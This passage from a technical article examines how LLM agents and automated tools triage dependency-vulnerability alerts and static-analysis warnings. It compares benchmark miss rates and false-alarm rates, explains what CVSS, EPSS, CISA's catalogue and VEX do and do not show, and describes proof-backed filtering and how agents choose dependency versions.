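Filtering by function calls can remove many false alerts. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, it cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones. That isn't strong evidence that the filter is safe, because the researchers had confirmed the nine partly by searching for references to the vulnerable functions, and both the filter and that search could have missed a hidden route to a vulnerable function.

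*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) is a better test. Five annotators with software and security experience spent about half an hour on each of 75 cases from 35 Go, Python and Java projects, and found 22 real vulnerabilities. The cases came from pull requests that mentioned a vulnerability and changed a dependency file, which may be why the share of real vulnerabilities is higher than in Zhou and colleagues' sample. Each agent received the project's code and a vulnerability's CVE number, and had ten minutes to look up the flaw and reach a verdict. The table gives averages over three runs for six of the nine models.

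| Model | Real vulnerabilities missed | "Affected" verdicts that were right | Cost per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12% | 76% | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 89% | $1.08 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 78% | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 75% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47% | 79% | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 63% | $0.03 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 89%, but still missed more than a quarter of the real vulnerabilities. The set contained only 22 real vulnerabilities, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 comes to three or four cases, so the ranking is uncertain. The small sample is less likely to explain why miss rates were high overall.

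The agents also had to give a reason whenever they judged a project unaffected, and all of them did worse on this than on the verdict. GPT-5.5's score fell to 78%, although some of the reasons marked wrong were defensible. Teams need the reason to know when to recheck a dismissal. For example, a dismissal that depends on a setting needs rechecking when someone changes that setting.

Shi and colleagues also ran conventional tools on the 30 Go cases. Their published rates imply that OSV-Scanner flagged all seven real vulnerabilities and 22 false alarms when it matched versions alone, and six real vulnerabilities and 15 false alarms with its reachability analysis on. Removing seven false alarms isn't worth missing one real vulnerability if nobody reviews the removed alerts. Another tool, govulncheck, flagged only two of the seven, partly because it has to build the project first and completed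 only 19 of the 30 cases.

Barsch and colleagues' C and C++ cases were even harder. Working alone, the eight models they tested missed 26% to 65% of the 18 exploitable vulnerabilities, even though "potentially affected" counted as a correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in Shi and colleagues' test, missed 46%. Six of the eight models also raised frequent false alarms, flagging the application about two-thirds of the time or more when the library had no known vulnerability.

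Letting an agent revise its work after a review helped in some pairings of agent and reviewer. Reviews from a panel of four models cut Qwen 3.8's miss rate from 43% to 20%. When a single model did the reviewing, results got worse in five of 16 pairings. No model in either study had a miss rate low enough to justify letting it dismiss serious alerts unsupervised.

### Severity, exploitation and the existence of a fix

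An alert often comes with scores and labels that look like answers to the questions above. Each one answers a narrower question.

| Source | Question it answers | Common misuse |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | How severe is the flaw in itself? | Treating it as the risk to this project |
| EPSS score | How likely is exploitation somewhere in the next 30 days? | Treating a low score as proof of safety |
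| CISA's catalogue | Have attackers already exploited the flaw? | Treating absence as proof that they have not |
| VEX statement | Does the supplier say that its product is affected? | Applying it to a different product or setup |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 and above are high, and those of 9.0 and above are critical. The base score depends partly on whether an attacker needs the user's help and how much damage a successful attack does. A flaw rated 9.8 in code that never runs is less of a problem than one rated 5.3 on the login page. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns that it "should not be used alone to assess risk", in a passage quoted by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare.

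**EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, also comes from FIRST. Each day, its statistical model estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw within the next 30 days. The model draws on inputs such as the flaw's age, online mentions and published attack code, but uses no information about the project that received the alert. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* distinguishes this score from the percentile, which ranks a flaw against all others. A flaw can rank above most others and still have a low probability of exploitation, so an agent that confuses the two could badly misjudge it.

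A low score also covers only a short period. If a flaw stayed at 2% for a year and each month were independent, the chance of exploitation at some point would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, studied 600 vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Of those later added to CISA's catalogue, fewer than 20% had scored above 50% on EPSS beforehand. Even a well-calibrated model would give low scores to many flaws that attackers later use, because so many flaws score low. A low score is therefore a bad reason for closing an alert. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* recommends using EPSS only when there is no other evidence of current exploitation, and alongside other measures of risk.

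**CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue** lists flaws for which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has credible evidence of attacks. A listing is a strong reason to act quickly if the project is affected. But the catalogue is far from complete. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), it held 1,513 vulnerabilities when a similar list from the company VulnCheck held 4,599. *Ties at the Top* (2026) adds that the date of a listing does not show when exploitation began.

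**VEX**, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a machine-readable format in which a supplier can state whether a known flaw affects its product and, if not, why. Paperleaf's maintainers might publish a VEX statement that a flaw in a font library doesn't affect Paperleaf, because Paperleaf never calls the vulnerable function. That statement wouldn't cover a shop that also calls the font library directly. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX communicates a judgement without verifying it. For an agent, a VEX statement is another assurance, and Liu and Gao found that models accept false assurances too readily.

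Whether a fix exists affects what a team should do about an alert, but not whether the alert is true. If a small, compatible update fixes the flaw, installing it may take less effort than proving that the code is unreachable. If there is no fix, the team can switch off the affected feature or replace the package. Dismissing the alert because there is nothing to install hides a real problem. It is more honest to snooze the alert until a patch appears, which GitHub has allowed since 2023, according to InfoQ (2023).

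### Gaps in the advisory data

All of this depends on records that may be late, incomplete or missing. Dependabot raises alerts only for advisories that GitHub has reviewed, and GitHub warns that new vulnerabilities can take time to appear. It also raises no alerts for GitHub Actions, the reusable steps of automated builds, if a project identifies them by commit hash instead of version number. Security-conscious teams often use hashes to stop anyone from changing the code an action runs, and so lose these alerts.

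Many advisories do not name the vulnerable functions in machine-readable form, so a reachability tool has no function to search for. The Go vulnerability database is an exception, and Zhou and colleagues used it to automatically reduce 121 alerts in 12 Go projects to 31. For other languages, someone has to identify the functions from the advisory's text or the fix. An agent can do this, but if it picks the wrong function, it may correctly conclude that the project never calls that function and dismiss a real vulnerability.

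NIST, the US standards agency, used to try to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would routinely do so only for certain groups, because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists these groups as flaws in CISA's catalogue, flaws affecting US federal systems and flaws in designated critical software. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for immediate analysis.

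NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, and it reanalyses a changed record only if it learns that the change materially affects its analysis. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. People can request analysis by email.

A flaw in a small npm package could easily fall outside all three groups. A triage program that treats a blank severity field as zero, or closes everything not marked "high", would dismiss the alert because nobody had scored it. The program should treat a missing score as unknown. Dependabot is probably less exposed to this problem than scanners that rely on NIST's product lists, since GitHub reviews advisories itself.

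### What a rule, a triage model and a repository analysis can know

Dependabot can close alerts by rule, without a language model. GitHub's *Dependabot auto-triage rules* describes a preset rule that dismisses certain low-impact flaws in npm development dependencies, such as those that at worst slow down a build. It is on by default for public repositories and optional for private ones. Organisations with a paid security licence can write their own rules based on severity, package name or type of weakness. The rules run before notifications go out, so a developer may never be notified of an alert that a badly written rule closed.

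Automatic dismissal rules are predictable, and GitHub can reopen an alert they dismissed when the package moves from development to production or when certain details of the advisory change. But a rule based on severity or package name won't reopen the alert if a developer starts calling the vulnerable function, because that changes neither.

The software company Kilo sells an agent that assesses alerts in two stages. According to Kilo's *Find, fix, and prove which dependency alerts matter*, a fast model first reads the advisory, the severity and the dependency details without opening the repository. It can mark the alert for dismissal, human review or deeper analysis. In the deeper analysis, another model searches the code for uses of the package and ways to reach the flaw. Customers can have the agent dismiss alerts automatically under a policy they set.

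| Question | Dependabot rule | Triage from the advisory | Analysis of the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the version installed? | Relies on the alert | Relies on the alert | Can check the lockfile |
| Does it run in production? | Sees the declared scope | Sees the declared scope | Can look for imports |
| Is the code reachable? | Cannot tell | Can only guess | Can trace calls, with gaps |
| Is the risky feature switched on? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Only if the repository holds the live settings |

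An example in Kilo's *Why Most Dependency Alerts Don't Matter* shows why few alerts should be dismissed at the first stage. An engineer spent 45 minutes on a critical alert about lodash, a JavaScript library, before concluding that the project couldn't reach the vulnerable function. The agent later reached the same kind of conclusion about a lodash alert by tracing how the code used the library, which it couldn't have learned from the advisory. Dismissal at the first stage makes sense only for reasons visible there, such as a flaw that affects only Windows when the project is known to run on Linux.

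Kilo argues that people can verify the agent's reasoning "in seconds" because it lists its steps. That seems right when the agent has found a route to the vulnerable code, but not when it claims that no route exists, since the reader would have to repeat the search. In 37 of the 96 assessments that Barsch and colleagues reviewed, the agent treated missing evidence as evidence. Kilo says that most alerts in its own repositories were unreachable but doesn't report how often the agent missed a reachable one.

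### One alert worked through

The invented web shop gets a second alert. The shop's spreadsheet package depends on Zipwren, which unpacks compressed files. In versions before 3.0.0, unpacking a specially built archive can write files anywhere on the server. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 on CVSS, and an agent collects the other information needed to decide whether the alert can be dismissed.

| Question | Finding | Evidence |
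|---|---|---|
| Installed? | Yes, a single copy of 2.6.1 | Lockfile of the deployed build |
| In production? | Yes | The shop's server code imports the spreadsheet package |
| Reachable? | Only through the supplier import page, which is off | Source code and the settings file |
| Exploited? | Not in CISA's catalogue; EPSS score 0.4% | That day's data |
| Fixed? | In 3.0.0, which the spreadsheet package doesn't accept yet | Registry |

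A reachability tool also reports "not reachable", but the agent ignores this. The tool would report it whether the import page was on or off, because it misses the web framework's calls to the page's code. The agent relies on the setting instead, because no supplier can send Zipwren an archive while the page is off. It recommends dismissal and records the setting as the reason, so that the dismissal can expire if the setting changes.

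Now suppose that in June someone switched the import page on in production, using a server variable that overrides the settings file and isn't in the repository. Everything else in the table stays the same, but the dismissal is wrong because any supplier with a login can upload a harmful archive. The alert should stay open, and the team should switch the page off until the spreadsheet package accepts Zipwren 3.0.0.

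Errors in the other rows would not reverse the decision. If the installed version turned out to be patched, the dismissal would still be right, for a different reason. A listing in CISA's catalogue would make a mistake more serious, but it wouldn't enable the page. The agent should therefore spend its remaining effort checking that one setting, by reading its live value or asking whoever runs the server. If it can do neither, reachability is "unknown" and the alert stays open.

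## Filtering false alarms from code scanners

Warnings from code scanners, like dependency alerts, are often false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied an analyser that the Chinese internet company Tencent built for its own code. They estimated that over 90% of its warnings in the advertising division were false alarms. A reviewer there spends about ten minutes on each warning, and a second person spends another ten on any that the first judges false.

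An agent can investigate a warning for less than 20 cents. In several tests, agents filtered out most of the false alarms this way, but they usually dismissed some real vulnerabilities too. The number of real vulnerabilities they dismissed depended heavily on the type of weakness.

### Why analysers flag harmless code

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, illustrate the problem with a short Java program that runs a system command. Simplified, it does this:

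```java
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");    // fixed text
map.put("keyB", param);        // text from a visitor
String bar = map.get("keyA");  // the fixed text again
exec("echo " + bar);
```

The map is a HashMap, which stores each value under a name called a key. The program stores the visitor's text under `keyB` but only reads the fixed text under `keyA`, so nothing the visitor typed reaches the command. CodeQL and Semgrep still report a possible command injection. They detect that untrusted text entered the map and that something from the map reached a command, but they don't track the keys.

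Tracking every key of every container would slow down the analysis of a large program. Programs also often compute keys while they run, so the analyser couldn't always know them. When security tools can't tell which value a program will retrieve, they mostly assume the dangerous one. According to Du and colleagues, Tencent does this deliberately because it prefers false alarms to missed bugs.

Many false alarms have little to do with this kind of imprecision. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) reviewed 500 false alarms from the ten noisiest CodeQL security rules in a collection of open-source Java projects.

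| Why the finding was harmless | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code contains a check or limit that the rule missed | 36.6% | Apache Jena deletes a dataset named in a web request, but only if the name is on its list of datasets |
| The code runs where attackers can't reach it | 29.4% | An offline evaluation tool in Apache Tika builds database commands from text |
| Only trusted people or systems control the data or see the output | 27.6% | Apache Kylin uses text from a request in a file path, but only administrators can send that request |
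| The program does release a lock that the rule thought it might keep | 5.0% | RocketMQ releases the lock in a cleanup block |
| The data goes somewhere harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes network data to an internal stream, which no browser displays |

CodeQL had usually matched the pattern it was designed to find, but in more than half of the cases it lacked a fact about where the code runs or whom the project trusts. Some of those facts depend on the team's policies. For example, administrators of individual projects can make the Kylin request, so a company that gives each customer a project to administer might well consider the same finding a real vulnerability. An agent can't determine from the code who counts as trusted, so the team has to tell it.

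### How an agent investigates a finding

Xiong and Zhang gave agents a scanner's warning and access to the code, and asked whether the warning was real. They then examined 256 false alarms that Claude Sonnet 4 had accepted as real when it answered a single prompt but rejected when it used SWE-agent, an open-source framework that lets a model open and search files and run commands. A typical run took 11 steps and opened two files.

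In one of these cases, a file name seemed to come from the visitor's request. The agent opened the helper class that supplied it and found that its method always returned the word "bar". In another, a database query used text from a cookie unless (7 × 18) + 106 was greater than 200. The agent calculated that the sum was 232, so the cookie's text could never reach the query. A third finding concerned weak encryption, but the code used it only if a setting was missing. The agent opened the settings file and found that it specified stronger encryption.

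Agents that failed to recognise a false alarm had often found a different problem. Several of the encryption programs print technical error details to the visitor's browser. The agents noticed this and called the encryption alarm real, although the encryption was fine. Xiong and Zhang count such answers as wrong because their question covered only the reported weakness, but they acknowledge that a team might still find the information useful.

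### Results on the OWASP Benchmark

The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of 2,740 small Java programs. 1,415 contain a planted vulnerability, and the other 1,325 only look as if they do. Xiong and Zhang ran four scanners (CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern), and 98.3% of the harmless programs were flagged by at least one of them.

They then tried three agent frameworks: SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider. OpenHands gives the model an editor and a terminal, and Aider typically answers in one round. They ran each framework with three models from 2025. The table shows the share of harmless programs still flagged afterwards.

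| Model | Single prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, cut the false-alarm rate by 92 percentage points at about 15 cents per finding. DeepSeek Chat did slightly worse as an agent than with a single prompt. In 145 cases, it answered correctly with a single prompt but wrongly called a harmless program vulnerable when run with SWE-agent. With more freedom to explore, it had moved from checking the scanner's finding to looking for new problems, and its written reasons cited issues the scanner hadn't raised, such as missing cookie settings and unhandled errors.

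### Real vulnerabilities that the best setup dismissed

That table covers only the harmless programs, so Xiong and Zhang also ran the best combination on the 1,415 vulnerable ones. In the 1,411 runs it completed, it dismissed 314 real vulnerabilities, a miss rate of 22.25%.

| Weakness | Vulnerable programs | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection | 42 | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 246 | 0.4% |
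| SQL injection | 272 | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 126 | 2.4% |
| Cookie allowed over unencrypted connections | 36 | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation (untrusted data stored among trusted data) | 83 | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 130 | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 129 | 84.5% |

The published rates imply that the last four types account for 289 of the 314 wrong dismissals, though they make up only about a quarter of the vulnerable programs. The miss rate for all other types together was about 2.4%.

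An agent can check a possible injection by tracing whether untrusted text from a visitor reaches a dangerous operation. A weak hashing method has no such path to trace, so the reviewer has to know that the method is outdated and judge whether that matters for this use. According to Xiong and Zhang, the agent may have dismissed such findings as advice on good practice, or relied on protections that didn't exist. The second error fits the trust in false assurances that Liu and Gao measured. Weak cryptography and cookie settings were also among the main sources of the false alarms the agent failed to clear, so it wasn't simply too lenient with these types.

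A team could let the agent dismiss injection findings but not findings of the four weak types. On the benchmark, this would have cut wrong dismissals from 314 to 25, but up to 297 of the 1,325 harmless programs would have stayed on the list because they belong to those four types. These numbers somewhat overstate how well the rule works, since the rule is based on the same results.

### Alerts from real projects

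The benchmark's programs are short and artificial, and the models may have seen them in training. Given only a program's name, the models guessed its label no better than chance, but they may still have known some of the code. Xiong and Zhang therefore also sampled 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, and judged 31 of them false and 19 real. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. Some totals are lower because not every run finished.

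| Setup | False alarms recognised | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The setup in the first row recognised 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest rate in the test, but also dismissed two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities. Choosing a setup by the first number alone would have meant choosing the most dangerous one. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, which did best on the benchmark, ranked in the middle here. Small differences between the rows mean little, because there were so few alerts and one person supplied most of the labels.

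A third test used 50 CodeQL alerts from five C and C++ projects. The fixes for the tested versions appeared 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. With SWE-agent, the model recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed one of 28 correct alerts. With a single prompt, it recognised only eight of the false alarms, even when the prompt included every file that the agent had opened. The gain therefore came from investigating step by step rather than from having more text. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms claimed only that a variable was never used, which an agent can disprove with a text search, so the score is weak evidence about vulnerabilities that are hard to judge.

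Du and colleagues tested ways to filter false alarms on 433 warnings at Tencent about three kinds of programming error. Of these warnings, 105 pointed to real bugs. The best method, which combined a model with static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, but also dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues suggest that one version could replace a round of human review "without compromising reliability", but that version dismissed 14% of the real bugs, which is hard to reconcile with their claim.

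Results also vary widely between sets of warnings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four hand-labelled sets, mostly of code-quality warnings. The best score for recognising false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Letting several runs vote or debate rarely helped.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 findings

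The calculation below applies the rates from Xiong and Zhang's best benchmark setup to a hypothetical scan with 1,000 findings, 100 of them real.

$$900 \times 0.063 \approx 57 \text{ false alarms kept} \qquad 100 \times 0.7775 \approx 78 \text{ real vulnerabilities kept}$$

About 135 findings remain, and 58% of them are real, up from 10%. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 23 hours instead of 167. The team will notice this improvement immediately, but it won't notice that 22 of the 865 dismissed findings were real vulnerabilities. Only about one dismissal in 40 is wrong, so someone who rechecks 20 of them has a roughly 60% chance of finding no mistakes.

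The number of real findings the agent hides depends on the type of vulnerability. The benchmark rates suggest that it would hide about one of the 100 real findings if all were SQL injections, but about 84 if all concerned weak hashing. A team therefore needs to know what its scanner mostly reports before applying an overall miss rate to its own findings.

### EVIDENT: the model prepares and an analyser decides

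Newer models still dismiss real bugs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several 2026 models on 200 warnings about drivers in Android's Linux kernel, 40 of which pointed to real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed between 27.5% and 45% of the real bugs, depending on the software and instructions it was used with. Stronger models released since then may miss fewer.

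Li and colleagues argue that a model's explanation is the wrong kind of evidence for a dismissal, which, like a "not reachable" verdict, has to hold for every possible run. Some static analysers can prove that an error is impossible in a small piece of code, though not in a whole kernel. In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, the model's only job is to prepare a piece small enough to analyse:

1. The original scanner's warning identifies where untrusted data enters, which operation may go wrong and which steps lie between them. The model can't change any of this.
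2. The model looks up the surrounding kernel code and writes a harness, a small C program that creates the objects the driver needs and then calls the driver's real code.
3. Every number that the harness feeds into the driver has to cover the full range of its type. The model decides where such a number enters but can't pick its value.
4. Three automatic checks look for mistakes in the harness. They test whether its setup code has narrowed an input, whether the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and whether it skips a reported step on the way there. The model gets a chance to repair a harness that fails.
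5. An analyser called Frama-C/Eva calculates ranges that cover every value the harness could produce. If the reported error is impossible for all of them, EVIDENT dismisses the warning. If the error remains possible, or the analysis fails, the warning stays open.

One of the 40 bugs shows why the third step matters. An audio driver has an array with 16 places and rejects any input above 16 before it starts writing. The input is a 64-bit number that can be negative, and after the check the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is below 16, but it becomes 17 in the 32-bit variable, so the driver writes past the end of the array. Both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had overlooked the bug.

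A harness written by a model might reasonably limit this input to values between 0 and 16. Eva would then correctly prove the harness safe, even though the real driver was still vulnerable. The full-range rule prevents this mistake.

The table compares EVIDENT with weakened versions of itself and with systems that leave the verdict to the model, all using GPT-5.5. BugLens is an earlier filter for kernel warnings.

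| System | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT without the three checks | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT without the checks or the full-range rule | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, but GPT-5.5 can overrule Eva | 98 | 4 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |

With three other models, EVIDENT removed between 78 and 98 false alarms and again dismissed no real bugs. A weaker model mostly produced more harnesses that failed the checks. Those warnings stayed open, which left more warnings to read but hid no bugs. Telling Codex to be careful helped, but it still dismissed 11 real bugs. When GPT-5.5 saw Eva's result and then made the decision itself, it removed fewer false alarms and dismissed more real bugs than when the decision was left to Eva. For three of the four real bugs it dismissed,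 GPT-5.5 got C's integer rules wrong.

EVIDENT's record is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that it will never miss a bug. Eva's proof covers only the harness, and the three checks can't prove that the harness behaves like the driver in every relevant way. Even if the true miss rate were 5%, a test with 40 independent bugs would show no misses about 13% of the time. All but one of the bugs came from the same scanner. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on these 200 warnings, although they used a different model from those in the final test.

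The method also works only where an analyser can rule out the reported error, and such analysers exist for memory and number errors in C. Weak hashing doesn't cause an error that Eva could detect, so the method can't currently help with the findings that agents were worst at judging on the benchmark.

### Checking the facts behind a verdict

*VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise in which the model still interprets the code but has to cite facts that a program can check. Suppose a scanner warns that a program uses part of an object before setting it, and the model replies that a helper function sets it first. VulnSAGE checks whether the program really passes that object to the helper. If the cited fact is wrong and the model can't correct it, the claim doesn't count. VulnSAGE labels a warning "uncertain" if there is no supported claim either way.

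With GPT-5.5, VulnSAGE rejected 89 of 97 false alarms in C and C++ code and wrongly dismissed four of 90 real defects. All four were among the 40 defects from real projects, so its miss rate there was 10%, compared with about 4% overall. The other 50 defects came from artificial test programs. On the real projects, an older method that simply asks GPT-5.5 for a verdict did almost as well, with 75 correct decisions out of 87 compared with VulnSAGE's 77. VulnSAGE had a clearer advantage in helping to demonstrate the defects. Attempts to trigger them in a running program succeeded for 25 of its findings and only three of the older method's.

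### Three policies and their costs

A team can let the agent dismiss findings, have it rank them for people to read, or accept a dismissal only if it comes with a proof that a program can check. The table applies each policy to the same 1,000 findings. It uses Xiong and Zhang's benchmark rates for the first two rows and EVIDENT's results with GPT-5.5 for the third. Because those results come from different programming languages and kinds of error, the comparison is only a rough guide.

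| Policy | Findings to read | Reading time | Real vulnerabilities hidden | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent dismisses | 135 | 23 hours | 22 | $150 |
| Agent ranks, people read everything | 1,000 | 167 hours | 0 | $150 |
| Agent dismisses only with a proof | 426 | 71 hours | None seen in tests | $500 |

Letting the agent dismiss findings takes the least work and is easiest to defend where the agent's miss rate is known to be low, as it was for injection vulnerabilities on the benchmark. Xiong and Zhang advise against unconditional automatic dismissal. A team that allows it anyway should at least keep findings open when the model gives no usable reply, as the filter in *QASecClaw* (2026) does.

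Ranking keeps every finding on the list, but people who stop after the first 135 miss the same 22 vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities at least stay open, so someone may get to them later. Finding most of the vulnerabilities can require reading much of the list. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) describes a model trained to score functions by how likely they are to be vulnerable. To catch 306 of 322 vulnerable functions, it had to flag 4,031 of 7,270 functions, so reviewers would have had to read 55% of the functions to find 95% of the vulnerable ones. Scanner findings may be easier or harder to rank than whole functions.

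Requiring a proof leaves about three times as much to read as letting the agent dismiss findings without one. EVIDENT also needs about ten minutes of computing per warning, though it can process many at once, and someone must first build models of the surrounding system. That effort makes most sense for code in which a single missed bug would do serious harm, such as a kernel.

### Correcting the rule instead of the finding

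When the same kind of false alarm recurs, a team can change the scanner's rule. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote CodeQL rules to recognise harmless patterns they had found in their review, such as a lock that the program releases in a cleanup block. The new rules removed 409 of the 500 false alarms they had studied, but only 15.8% of the results in the full dataset, because many patterns were specific to one project. The rewritten rules also removed seven of the 56 results that pointed to known vulnerabilities.

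Coding agents can sometimes adapt such rules to a project. Sajadi and colleagues gave two agents, Codex and Claude Code, 50 false alarms and asked them to fix the rule behind each one without missing known vulnerabilities. The agents succeeded in 56% and 62% of the tasks when given the researchers' own rules as templates, but each succeeded in only 28% without them.

A changed rule is easier to review than hundreds of separate dismissals, and it gives the same result every time it runs. But a mistake in the rule hides every finding that fits the pattern, including future ones. Before adopting the rule, the team should run it on old versions of the project with known vulnerabilities and check that it still reports the ones the original rule found.

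## Choosing which version to install

Once a team accepts that a dependency alert is real, the next step is to choose a version that fixes the problem. The right choice depends on what the registry and the advisory database contain that day. Without current data, a language model has information only about the releases in its training data, which ends months before most people use the model. Grounding means giving the model current registry and advisory data when it chooses a version.

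Without grounding, a model can go wrong in four ways. The examples use Paperleaf, the PDF package whose versions from 2.0.0 up to 4.1.2 contain a known flaw.

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The version doesn't exist | 4.1.9, which nobody has released | The installation fails |
| The version has a known vulnerability | 4.0.0 | It installs normally, and a scanner may raise an alert later |
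| The version is stale, meaning older than the latest stable release | 4.1.2 after 4.6.0 has come out | It installs normally, and an update bot may propose a newer one |
| The model wrongly advises no change | The shop stays on 3.4.0 | Nothing happens |

Recommending a version that doesn't exist is the easiest of these errors to notice and often the least harmful. Wrong advice to keep the current version looks the same as correct advice to do so, which makes it the hardest to notice.

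### Why models remember old versions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They asked for Python code with a version number beside each third-party library. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no tools for looking anything up.

The models typically chose versions released 9 to 31 months before their training data ended, so the training cutoff explains only part of the problem. Models seem to repeat the versions they saw most often, and older releases have had more time to appear in tutorials and answers. All ten models favoured the same few releases. For NumPy, a library for numerical work, they gave version 1.24.3 in 43% of all answers.

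Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks included at least one version with a known vulnerability. In 72% to 91% of those cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended. Version 41.0.3 of Python's cryptography package, for example, installs without error but has seven known vulnerabilities. Between 9% and 21% of the versions did not match any release available on PyPI.

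These rates are higher than a typical project should expect, because Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. They also sampled those libraries roughly evenly instead of by popularity.

Old versions often failed to work at all. Wang and colleagues installed each set of versions under Python 3.12 and ran a type checker, which looks for calls to functions that the installed version doesn't have. Only 20% to 63% of the tasks passed, and most of the failures happened during installation. In a further experiment, they traced these installation failures to the choice of version rather than to mistakes in the code.

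Asking the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an outside source substantially reduced both vulnerabilities and compatibility failures.

### What agents chose in real pull requests

A coding agent can query a registry, so it might choose versions better than a model without tools. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, Purdue University, January 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in public GitHub projects. The same study has also circulated as *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, so the two titles don't count as independent evidence.

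The pull requests come from a dataset in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) that covers the work of five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Singla and colleagues used the part covering repositories with more than 100 stars. The agents opened those pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025 (*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, 2026), so the results describe older agents than those now in use.

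For each added or updated dependency, the Purdue researchers checked whether an advisory about the chosen version was already public at the time.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Choices with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
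| Share of those that need a major-version upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies fixed or removed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents and people were probably doing different work, which could partly explain why agents appear to do worse on nearly every line. The figures imply that people made an average of 9.6 dependency changes per pull request, while agents made 1.6. Some of the human pull requests may have been large clean-ups that removed many vulnerable versions at once. Additions made up 45% of the agents' changes, and an agent building a new feature mostly adds packages and has few old ones to fix.

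Whether agents or people introduce vulnerable versions more often depends on the unit of measurement. Per 100 dependency changes, agents introduced 1.7 vulnerable versions and people introduced 1.0. Per 100 pull requests, agents introduced about 2.8 and people about 10. Neither unit is clearly the right one, because neither compares how agents and people would handle the same task.

Singla and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the human figures only as context. They did not test whether the difference between 2.46% and 1.64% was statistically significant. A simple test would be misleading anyway, because changes in the same pull request are related. For example, one pull request that copies an old manifest could add dozens of vulnerable versions. The vulnerabilities agents introduced were less severe on average, with 12.0% rated critical, compared with 23.3% of those people introduced.

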